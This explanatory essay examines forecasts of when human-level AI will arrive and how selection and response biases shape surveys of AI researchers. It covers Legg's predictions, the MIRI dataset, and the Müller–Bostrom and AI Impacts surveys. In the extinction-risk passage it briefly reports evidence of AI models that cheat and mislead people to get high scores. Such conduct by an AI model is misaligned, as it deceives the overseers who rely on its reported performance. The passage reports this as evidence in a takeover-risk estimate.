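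In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports small groups working on long-term questions, began a programme on neural computation with Hinton as its director. LeCun and Bengio joined. The funding was modest, but the programme gave scattered believers in neural networks regular meetings and colleagues who took them seriously. Hinton deliberately invited people who shared his interest. When the organisers of the main machine-learning conference rejected a workshop on deep learning in 2007, the group held its own alongside the conference.

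The decisive result came in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. A program erred if the right label was not among its five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 2011 winner's error rate had been 25.8%, so conventional methods had stopped improving. The network's design descended from LeCun's of the 1980s, and it ran on two graphics cards made for video games. Within two years nearly every serious entrant used neural networks.

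The minority had been right that neural networks would learn what nobody could write down as rules, but they had much less insight into when machines would match people. Until about 2022, Hinton thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind after seeing what large language models could do.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, two years before the ImageNet result. Hassabis and Legg had met at University College London's Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience. Hassabis gave his plan as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else" in a profile described in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He has said the founders expected the project to take about twenty years.

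Using the term AGI itself marked someone as part of a small group. According to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), when an author needed a book title, Legg suggested adding "general" to "artificial intelligence", and he and a few others spread the term in online forums, though someone else had used it earlier. Most researchers at the time thought AGI was 50 to 100 years away, if it was possible at all. Legg recalls people asking why they should work on its safety if it was not going to happen for a century. Those people had no reason to apply to DeepMind, so a company that announces it will build AGI has little need to ask applicants whether they believe in it.

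Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and other founders announced OpenAI in December 2015. They said AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Earlier that year Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI therefore appealed to people who thought AGI was both possible and dangerous, and disputes over the danger later led some of them to leave. Altman has recalled that prominent researchers mocked the stated aim of building AGI, but that it attracted talented people.

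DeepMind was founded to build AGI, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined in 2012 and succeeded Hassabis as its head in August 2026, still describes AGI as the company's guiding ambition, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he said two to three. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI seriously. His public statements may not exactly match his private estimate.

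### Legg's forecast

Legg's forecast is unusually useful because he made it before DeepMind existed and gave a range. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post, Legg (2009) wrote that he had predicted "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025" for the past ten years. When he tried to be more systematic, his most likely year was still 2025, but the average of his distribution was 2028 because he gave some probability to dates in the 2030s. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. Al Fin (2009) copied the figures that month in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, so nobody can have changed them afterwards.

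| Date | What Legg was forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | Most likely 2025, average 2028, 90% range 2018–2036 |
| 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 2024 | A system that can do "the sorts of cognitive things people can do" | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |
| September 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |
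| Late November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 |

Legg's definition of AGI has become more precise and perhaps easier to meet. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. His 2009 post did not specify which of these he meant by "roughly human level". In 2009 he also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did, but in September 2026 he called announcements of its arrival premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reports that he raised his estimate from 50% to 65% two months later, amid a run of scientific results produced with AI.

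Legg's estimate stayed at 50% for a long time even though he learned a good deal in that period. In 2011 he described his distribution as log-normal, which has a long tail of late dates, with its peak at 2025 and its average at 2028. That implies a probability of about 47% that AGI arrives by the end of 2026 and about 60% by the end of 2028. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, only 13 of the remaining 53 percentage points fall in the next two years, so someone with no other evidence should put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at about 25%. To be at 50% instead, Legg must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3, and to be at 65%, about 5.6. Part of that difference may come from using a less demanding definition of AGI.

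His reasons have held up less well than his predicted date. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^18 calculations per second by 2020, but the first to do so on the standard test did it in 2022. He thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and the main question was finding the right algorithms, but much of the progress since then has come from using vastly more computing power. He guessed that within ten years or so, learned generative models would do much of the work of the brain's cortex. Large language models fit that description fairly well, but they did not come from any of the techniques he listed.

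Legg's forecast also stands out partly because it did well. MIRI's collection contains 41 predictions made since 2000, so at least one was likely to look prescient. Legg repeated his date for more than a decade, which makes luck a weaker explanation, but repeating the same date still counts as only one guess.

### What had happened by late 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can now do things specialists thought were decades away. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the typical forecast was that AI would need about four decades to routinely devise and prove theorems worthy of top journals. In May 2026 an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of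 Mathematics*, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation." By autumn, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), AI had helped solve 10 of the 49 research problems in the FrontierMath open problems collection, and had solved five of those 10 without human help.

A result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came in September. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the construction covers versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid. Most people mean the version without one when they refer to the problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with the company's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge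 solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Alpöge's employer had an obvious interest in the claim, but readers did not have to trust him. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which a computer can check step by step. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its Mathlib library certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Few claims about AI can be tested without relying on anyone's opinion. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

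These results don't establish that AGI has arrived. A mathematician argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that even correct proofs do not justify predicting that machines will replace mathematicians. On this view, the purpose of mathematics is to discover significant truths and understand how they connect, and proof is only how mathematicians confirm them. Musk declared on 22 November that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived". LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to do so in about 20 hours, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports.

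Extinction risk is further from being settled. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI and now sits on the board of its foundation, bases the estimate on recent evidence, including AI models that cheat and mislead people to get high scores, but no takeover has happened that could test it.

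### Counting the other believers

The fact that believers in neural networks and AGI were right is not a reason to trust believers now, because it singles them out after the result is known. In 1863, enthusiasts in Paris founded a society to promote heavier-than-air flying machines, forty years before the Wright brothers flew. People in 1863 could consult only the enthusiasts of their time, most of whose designs never flew.

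The fair comparison is with every group that was confident in its own method at the time. The symbolic AI founders belong in it, as do Fifth Generation and Cyc, and so do others:

| Group | What it was confident of | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt and the Navy, 1958 | Perceptrons would lead to machines that talk and translate | Right about learning from examples, but about fifty years early |
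| Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 1986–2012 | Networks trained on examples would beat hand-written rules | Right |
| Numenta, founded by Jeff Hawkins in 2005 | A theory of the brain's cortex would lead to intelligent machines | Other methods overtook it |
| Ben Goertzel, 2006 | AGI was possible within ten years, given enough effort | Missed |
| Henry Markram, 2009 | A simulated human brain was possible within ten years | Missed |
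| DeepMind, 2010 | AGI would take about twenty years | Undecided |

Including the three earlier efforts, there are nine groups. One was clearly right, one was right about the method but badly wrong about timing, and one is undecided. The true success rate is probably lower than the list suggests, because groups that failed early left little record. But someone who dismissed all nine would have been right most of the time and still missed the most important development in the field. The list is a reason to examine confident minorities' evidence, but not to adopt their probabilities.

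The believers' persistence may itself be evidence for their method. Continuing for decades in an unpopular field means giving up money and status, so the people who do it may have evidence that outsiders lack. Suppose that one unfashionable method in twenty will eventually work, and that supporters persist for decades with 30% of the methods that will work but only 10% of those that won't. Persistence then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the chance that a method will work from 5% to about 14%, though the method is still more likely to fail than not.

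The neural-network researchers did have such evidence. In 2011 Schmidhuber's group won a contest in recognising German traffic signs, with 99.46% correct against 98.84% for people. The result was published, so it was private only in that most of the field wasn't paying attention. But Hinton had begun nearly forty years earlier, with little more to go on than an argument about the brain. Some people also persist because they are stubborn, as Lenat may have done in staying with Cyc for 39 years.

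The reply also applies less to recent recruits. Joining DeepMind in 2010 meant risking a scientific reputation, whereas joining an AGI company in 2026 brings high pay and prestige. People with weak evidence would join in 2026 almost as readily as people with strong evidence, so their decision provides little information about AGI.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about where AI is heading. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within about three decades at 10% to 20%, and Bengio has turned his research to safety. LeCun thinks such fears are misplaced and that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Anyone who defers to the people who were right about neural networks therefore still has to choose between their views.

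## AGI specialists compared with other AI researchers

By 2009 the people trying to build AGI had their own annual conference, which made it possible to compare their forecasts with those of researchers working on narrower problems. The early comparisons used small samples, but in all of them AGI specialists expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did.

### The 2009 questionnaire

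In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people attending the AGI-09 conference in Washington. Ben Goertzel had claimed in 2006 that AGI was possible within ten years, so he was not a neutral pollster. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that most of the 21 expected human-level AI within a few decades. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, their median date for an even chance of a machine passing the Turing test, by holding a conversation well enough to seem human, was 2040.

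Three years before AGI-09, researchers met at Dartmouth for AI@50, a conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. Few of them specialised in AGI. When asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of 123 respondents said "more than 50 years" and another 41% said "never". Part of the contrast with AGI-09 comes from the wording, because simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than holding a conversation. Even so, it is strange that *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the two sets of results as broadly in agreement.

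The AGI-09 respondents also said that $100 billion a year in extra funding would bring human-level AI forward by only a few years. Goertzel and his co-authors took this as a sign of sincerity, since the respondents would have received much of the money. The answer is evidence against the idea that they were exaggerating to attract grants. But many of them also thought that progress depended on breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, a flattering belief for members of a small, poorly funded specialty.

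### The MIRI collection of predictions

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, paid two researchers to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The list includes his own 2007 guess that AI would arrive in 2207. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong says he counted that guess as a non-expert prediction and no longer stands by it.

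Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 34% placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. If that conclusion were right, neither selection nor expertise would have made any visible difference to forecasts.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for experts. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", so an expert who gave a detailed argument counted as a non-expert. I. J. Good and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Ben Goertzel was among the non-experts, while the experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article that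 Minsky disowned. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats their other finding, that forecasters tend to put AI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, with a warning that the dataset is limited.

By 2015, a year before Grace reported the error, AI Impacts had already made its own cleaned version of the collection. It removed duplicates, survey averages, repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years and entries that were not about general AI, which left 65 predictions. For each person it recorded the year by which he or she seemed to consider human-level AI more likely than not. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives these medians for predictions made since 2000:

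| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers' AI predictions differ from those of other AI researchers by 18 years, which AI Impacts rounds to two decades. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty between the least optimistic.

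These groups are very small. Of the 13 AGI researchers, 11 (about 85%) gave dates earlier than the median for other AI researchers. Randomly dividing the 29 people into groups of 13 and 16 would produce a split at least that lopsided about 6% of the time. The recorded years are also rough, because someone who said only that AI would exist by 2060 was recorded as predicting 2060, even if she expected it in 2035.

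The sorting was informal too. Grace (2015) says in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that a colleague did it from his knowledge of the field and some web searches, and that he probably knew some of the predictions already. AI Impacts also did not check whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier, which matters because people tend to predict that AI is a similar number of years away whenever they make the prediction. The predictions span at least 12 years, so timing could explain most of the gap in the extreme case where every AGI researcher made their prediction at the start of the period and everyone else at the end.

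### How large the bias could be

AI Impacts used the gap to estimate the size of the selection bias. It listed several things that could make AGI researchers more optimistic than their colleagues, including selection, wishful thinking and the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. It could think of few that would make them less optimistic. If every cause makes AGI researchers more optimistic, none can explain more than the whole gap, so selection explains at most about two decades.

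The argument can be written as a sum:

gap = selection + other biases + effect of extra knowledge

The gap is 18 years, so selection cannot account for more than 18 unless another term is negative. The knowledge term could be, since AI Impacts says that expertise could go either way. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is and lengthens their timelines by 10 years, selection and the other biases must add up to 28 years, so selection alone could exceed 18. Knowledge has moved individual forecasters in both directions. Good pushed his date back, and Hinton brought his forward. Expertise may instead shorten timelines by a lot, in which case AGI researchers are mostly right to disagree with their colleagues and the selection bias is close to zero.

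Other AI researchers are also a selected group, so the 18 years measure only how much more optimistic AGI researchers are than people who had already chosen to work on AI. To allow for this, AI Impacts added a second gap, of several decades, between AI researchers and everyone else. But "everyone else" was six people who had chosen to make public predictions, and a much larger comparison found that outsiders were more optimistic than AI researchers. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked 200 authors from AI conferences when machines would be able to do most jobs, and their median date for an even chance was 2061. The median among 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program was 2039. Those readers were probably unusually interested in AI, so they can't stand in for the public, but their answers show that whether outsiders are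 more or less optimistic than AI researchers depends on which outsiders are asked.

The last step in AI Impacts' argument is sounder. If optimists leave a large group to form a small one, both groups become unrepresentative, the small one much more so. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI researchers specialise in AGI, and on average they expect it 20 years sooner than the other 950. The average for all 1,000 is then only one year earlier than the average for the 950. If everyone were equally well informed, the specialists' average would be 19 years too early and the others' one year too late.

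### Volunteering a prediction and answering a survey

The MIRI collection consists mostly of predictions that people chose to publish, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives reasons to expect such predictions to skew toward early dates. People who expect AI in ten years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in a hundred, and publishers have more reason to print what they write. Someone writing a book about the year 2050 will mention human-level AI if she expects it by then, but may not if she expects it in 2080.

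Record-keeping can add to the effect. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection listed Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's.

People can answer a survey without having a striking opinion, so AI Impacts compared published predictions with surveys of similar people. The AGI-09 respondents gave a median of 2040, seven years later than AGI researchers' public statements. In Alexander Kruel's interviews, AI researchers gave 2062, 11 years later than their group's public statements, while AGI researchers gave 2031, two years earlier than theirs. AI Impacts concluded that publication bias makes the typical published prediction less than a decade too early. The bias may be somewhat larger, because the years recorded for public statements are often later than the speakers really expected.

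Publication bias cannot explain the difference between AGI specialists and other AI researchers. The gap was 31 years in Kruel's interviews, where he approached the researchers.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom ran the best-known early survey. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, which is less demanding than the definition AI Impacts has used in its surveys since 2016. They sent out their questions between November 2012 and May 2013 and published the full results in 2016, although one copy of *Future progress in artificial intelligence* is dated 2025. The results therefore don't reflect what researchers thought after deep learning became dominant in the field.

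| Group | Answered | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
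| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI group made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. Its members may have been keener on the subject, but they also knew the pollsters, who had hosted the conferences and announced the survey there about ten days before it went out. The headline median for all 170 respondents was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, while the other groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Without the AGI group, the combined median would have been between 2048 and 2050. Walsh objected to the group's influence on the result in 2017, and his own survey, which used the same definition, was partly meant to find out what AI researchers outside AGI thought.

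The AGI group and the most-cited authors gave forecast dates only ten years apart, half the gap AI Impacts estimated. They differed more on what would follow. The AGI group's median probability that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of HLMI was 90%, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. On average, the AGI group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome for humanity at 24% and of an extremely good one at 28%, compared with 8% and 20% among the most-cited authors. In the AGI group, 46% considered *whole brain emulation* (copying a particular brain in software) among the most promising routes, but none of the most-cited authors did.

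This pattern is what we would expect if people enter AGI research because they think the stakes are enormous. But one of the two Oxford conferences was about the risks of AGI, so some of the group had just heard and discussed arguments about catastrophe. The survey did not record what they thought before they attended.

### Three late answers

Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the conference on the philosophy of AI, refused to take part because he thought the questionnaire was biased. He added that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". An answer of "never" from him would not have changed the medians, because Müller and Bostrom excluded such answers. For a 90% chance of HLMI, 28 of the 170 respondents chose "never". Counting those 28 as later than any date would move the median for 90% from the 50th to about the 60th percentile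 of the dated answers.

Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and the three who then answered differed more than the averages suggest. The two most-cited authors expected HLMI very early, with an average of 2025 for an even chance. The one from the philosophy conference was relatively sceptical, with a reported date earlier than the group's mean but decades later than its median. A few extremely late answers had raised that mean to 2092. The published differences imply either 2083 or 2103 for this respondent's date.

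The three answers show that some people ignored the first invitation for reasons other than disbelief, and that at least two of them were optimists. But they are weak evidence of how common disbelief was. Even if 63% of everyone who had not replied thought HLMI would never come, a random sample of three would have a 5% chance of containing only people who thought it would. And the three were not a random sample, since someone who considers the question foolish is probably harder to persuade to reply than someone who was busy. Müller and Bostrom could not follow up the Greek association, where nine in ten had not answered, because they had sent the invitation to a mailing list and could not tell who had replied.

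### Measuring the gap again in 2018

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) report a later, better-designed survey in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They approached people at random at two large general AI conferences and at a meeting on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. They avoided the term AGI and asked when machines would be able to do given shares of the tasks people are paid to do. Of those who finished the questionnaire, 119 came from the general conferences and 45 from the human-level AI meeting.

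In this survey, people at the human-level AI meeting were no more likely to respond than people at the general conferences. By the published counts, 37.5% of those approached at the human-level AI meeting finished the survey, compared with 42% at the others, although the completion rates stated in the text are different. After allowing for job, region and gender, attendees of the human-level AI meeting typically expected machines able to do 90% or 99% of tasks in about half as many years as attendees of the general conferences did. But individuals within each group disagreed widely, and conference, job, region and gender together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in people's median forecasts.

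Grace hoped the shape of the forecasts might show why AGI researchers are more optimistic. The planning fallacy might shorten everyone's timeline by the same proportion, selection should make the AGI researchers look like the most optimistic part of the wider field, and expertise might make them agree more closely with one another. With samples of 13 and 16 people, she found that all three explanations fitted the forecasts about equally well.

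The 2018 results also do not settle whether AGI specialists gave earlier dates because they knew more or because of the planning fallacy. The forecasts of people at the human-level AI meeting were about half as far away as those of the other group, but this proportional difference is not clear evidence of the planning fallacy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the forecasts, which makes any difference between groups appear proportional. The meeting's attendees also gave narrower ranges between their 10% and 90% dates, but this is not clear evidence of knowledge, because halving the time until every date also halves the range. The ranges were narrower by almost exactly the same proportion as the medians were earlier.

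## Surveys of AI authors and who answers them

Since 2016, AI Impacts has invited everyone who published at a few leading venues to take its surveys, so nobody has to judge who counts as an expert. This is meant to keep any one group from dominating the results, as AGI specialists did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The AI Impacts surveys are the closest thing to a poll of the whole AI research field.

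### Inviting a whole field

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, to take its surveys. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and invited around 20,000 researchers, every author from the six venues whose contact details it could find. AI Impacts described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk in the invitation, so people with strong views about extinction had no special reason to reply. It sent an advance notice and many reminders, and paid respondents about $50 each.

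Researchers answered the timing questions in one of two ways. Half gave the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The rest gave the probability that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, people who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date combines both halves. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves and takes the year when the average reaches 50%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that fitting and averaging both require judgment, so another analyst could get different dates from the same answers.

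The table gives the results of all four rounds. The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio, which also gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 HLMI date.

| Round | Answers | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that machines can take over every occupation | Want society to give AI safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 68% |
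| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 72% |

In 2016 researchers thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they thought it was 18 years away. The predicted date moved 19 years earlier over the four survey rounds. Thirteen years of that shift happened in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

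Each round surveys people who have recently published papers, so the averages can move because people change their minds or because new people join the field. The shift between 2022 and 2023 probably came mostly from people changing their minds. Fourteen months is a short time for a field's membership to change, and the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample. The change since 2016 is harder to interpret. Someone who began a doctorate in 2019 because neural networks had impressed her could not have answered the 2016 survey, and her arrival would shorten the field's average timeline even if nobody already in it had changed their mind.

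For the latest round, published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024. It got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Comparing people who replied with people who didn't cannot detect this gap, because researchers whose employers no longer let them publish are never invited.

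The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. In a much more recent Cybernews poll, from October 2026, 66% of respondents said that AGI already exists or will within five years, according to Playtech. But the poll was small, and its definition of AGI is far easier to meet than that of HLMI.

### The dispute over the 2023 survey

In January 2024, headlines reported that surveyed researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed this. Critics of the survey argue that few people answered the extinction questions, that worried researchers were more likely to take part, and that the funders had a stake in the result. AI Impacts replied to these and other objections in October 2025.

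AI Impacts wrote three versions of its extinction question and gave each respondent one at random. The versions received 1,321, 661 and 655 answers, so 95% of the 2,778 respondents answered one of them. The complaint that few people answered comes from a misunderstanding, since a reader who looked at a single version might see only a quarter of the sample. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Nearly all respondents also answered a separate question about how good or bad high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be in the long run, and the median probability they gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5%.

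Unworried people giving up at the extinction questions would not have changed the median answer, because 2,650 people, or 95%, finished the survey. Even if the 5% who left were the least worried, the true median would be at about the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers, and the answer there was still 5%. This argument is weaker for the 2022 round, which only 73% of respondents finished.

The more serious problem is that 85% of the people contacted in 2023 never replied. AI Impacts points out that a response rate of around 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. That shows the survey was competently run, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. More usefully, AI Impacts looked up available details about many of the people who did not reply and compared them with respondents.

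Women answered at about 66% of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Their lower response rate had little effect on the results because they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Even if their average extinction risk estimate were 10 percentage points lower than men's, correcting for it would lower the overall mean by only about a third of a point. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia answered at 84% of the average rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher extinction risk estimates, so their lower response rate makes the published timelines slightly too long and the published risk estimates slightly too low.

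Sex and region are only rough guides to opinion, and some people decline the survey because of their views. AI Impacts knows of a few cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people could be around 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts doubts the share is that high. At 10%, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. Suppose they would all have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did. In 2023, 58% of respondents put that chance at 5% or more. Including the non-respondents would lower the share to 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%.

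Paul Christiano asked how large the response bias could be in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online forum discussion of the results. If worried people are more likely to answer, their odds in the sample equal their odds in the field multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' response rates. On the most general version of the extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. If such people were twice as likely to answer, their true share of the field would be 31%. For it to be 10%, they would have to be eight times as likely to answer, which is hard to believe when the invitation did not mention risk. Twice as likely is quite believable, so the survey is stronger evidence that many researchers are worried than it is for any exact percentage.

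Another commenter in that discussion worked out that AI Impacts had spent about $138,000 paying respondents, and suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each $100. If the higher payment attracted enough of them, the same money would buy 1,380 answers, a response rate of about 35%. The margin of error would grow from about 1.9 points to 2.6, a small loss in exchange for hearing from another fifth of the people invited.

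Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund AI safety work, paid for the survey. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says that money for this kind of research is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Whether researchers recognise the organisers may matter more than the funding, since AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community and some researchers know its name. When AI Impacts varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation, response rates stayed similar.

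Some respondents may also write "5%" when they mean a chance too small to worry about. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the graduates saw example odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers are so easily swayed, partly because researchers who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates. That argument assumes that thinking more about the risk made their estimates more careful, which the survey cannot establish.

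### Thought and concern

AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The five possible answers ranged from "very little" (they couldn't remember thinking about it) to "a great deal" (they had a particular interest in the subject). Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which gives a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety.

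Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median extinction risk estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is the best evidence that activists did not produce the headline figure, since someone who has discussed the subject only a few times is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to warn others about it.

The matching medians can still hide real differences, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Rounding can also exaggerate small changes. In the 2024 results, the median rose from 5% to 10%, but across the three versions of the question, the share giving at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%, which was just enough to move the median. The mean on the general version rose by only about two points. The response rate also fell, so a modest change in who replied could account for a shift of that size.

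People who had thought more about the social impacts gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Perhaps the arguments for concern are good, and studying them makes people more worried. Or perhaps people who were already worried read more about the subject, which would be selection on prior belief within the field. Colleagues can also increase both thought and worry. A doctoral student whose office mates discuss extinction over lunch will think about it more and probably worry more, whatever the quality of the arguments.

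A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. Imagine a researcher who read a book about AI risk at 19 because the idea frightened her, and another who joined a seminar for the credit and came out alarmed. Both would tick "a great deal" and might both answer 20%, though only the first was concerned before she studied the subject. Kestin and Soares's survey of a Harvard audience cannot settle the matter either, because everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, and unconcerned people who had read little mostly did not attend.

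The association may also reflect a bias that the other checks don't address. Among people who have thought a great deal about the subject, those who concluded it was nonsense may be the least willing to answer another survey about it, as Dreyfus was. Respondents who had thought a great deal would then look more worried than such researchers are as a whole. This bias would not affect the 5% median among people who had thought little.

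### A bigger sample and a smaller share

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London is the largest of AI researchers so far. It had 4,260 respondents and took place in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models became common, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). That is 53% more than the 2023 AI Impacts survey. But the O'Donovan survey had a 4% response rate, which implies that roughly 100,000 people were invited.

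A larger sample reduces random error, which was already small in both surveys, but not response bias. With 4,260 respondents, the margin of error is about 1.5 points. If people with strong opinions about AI were twice as likely to reply, however, the result could be off by 15 points or more, and a sample ten times larger would be off by just as much.

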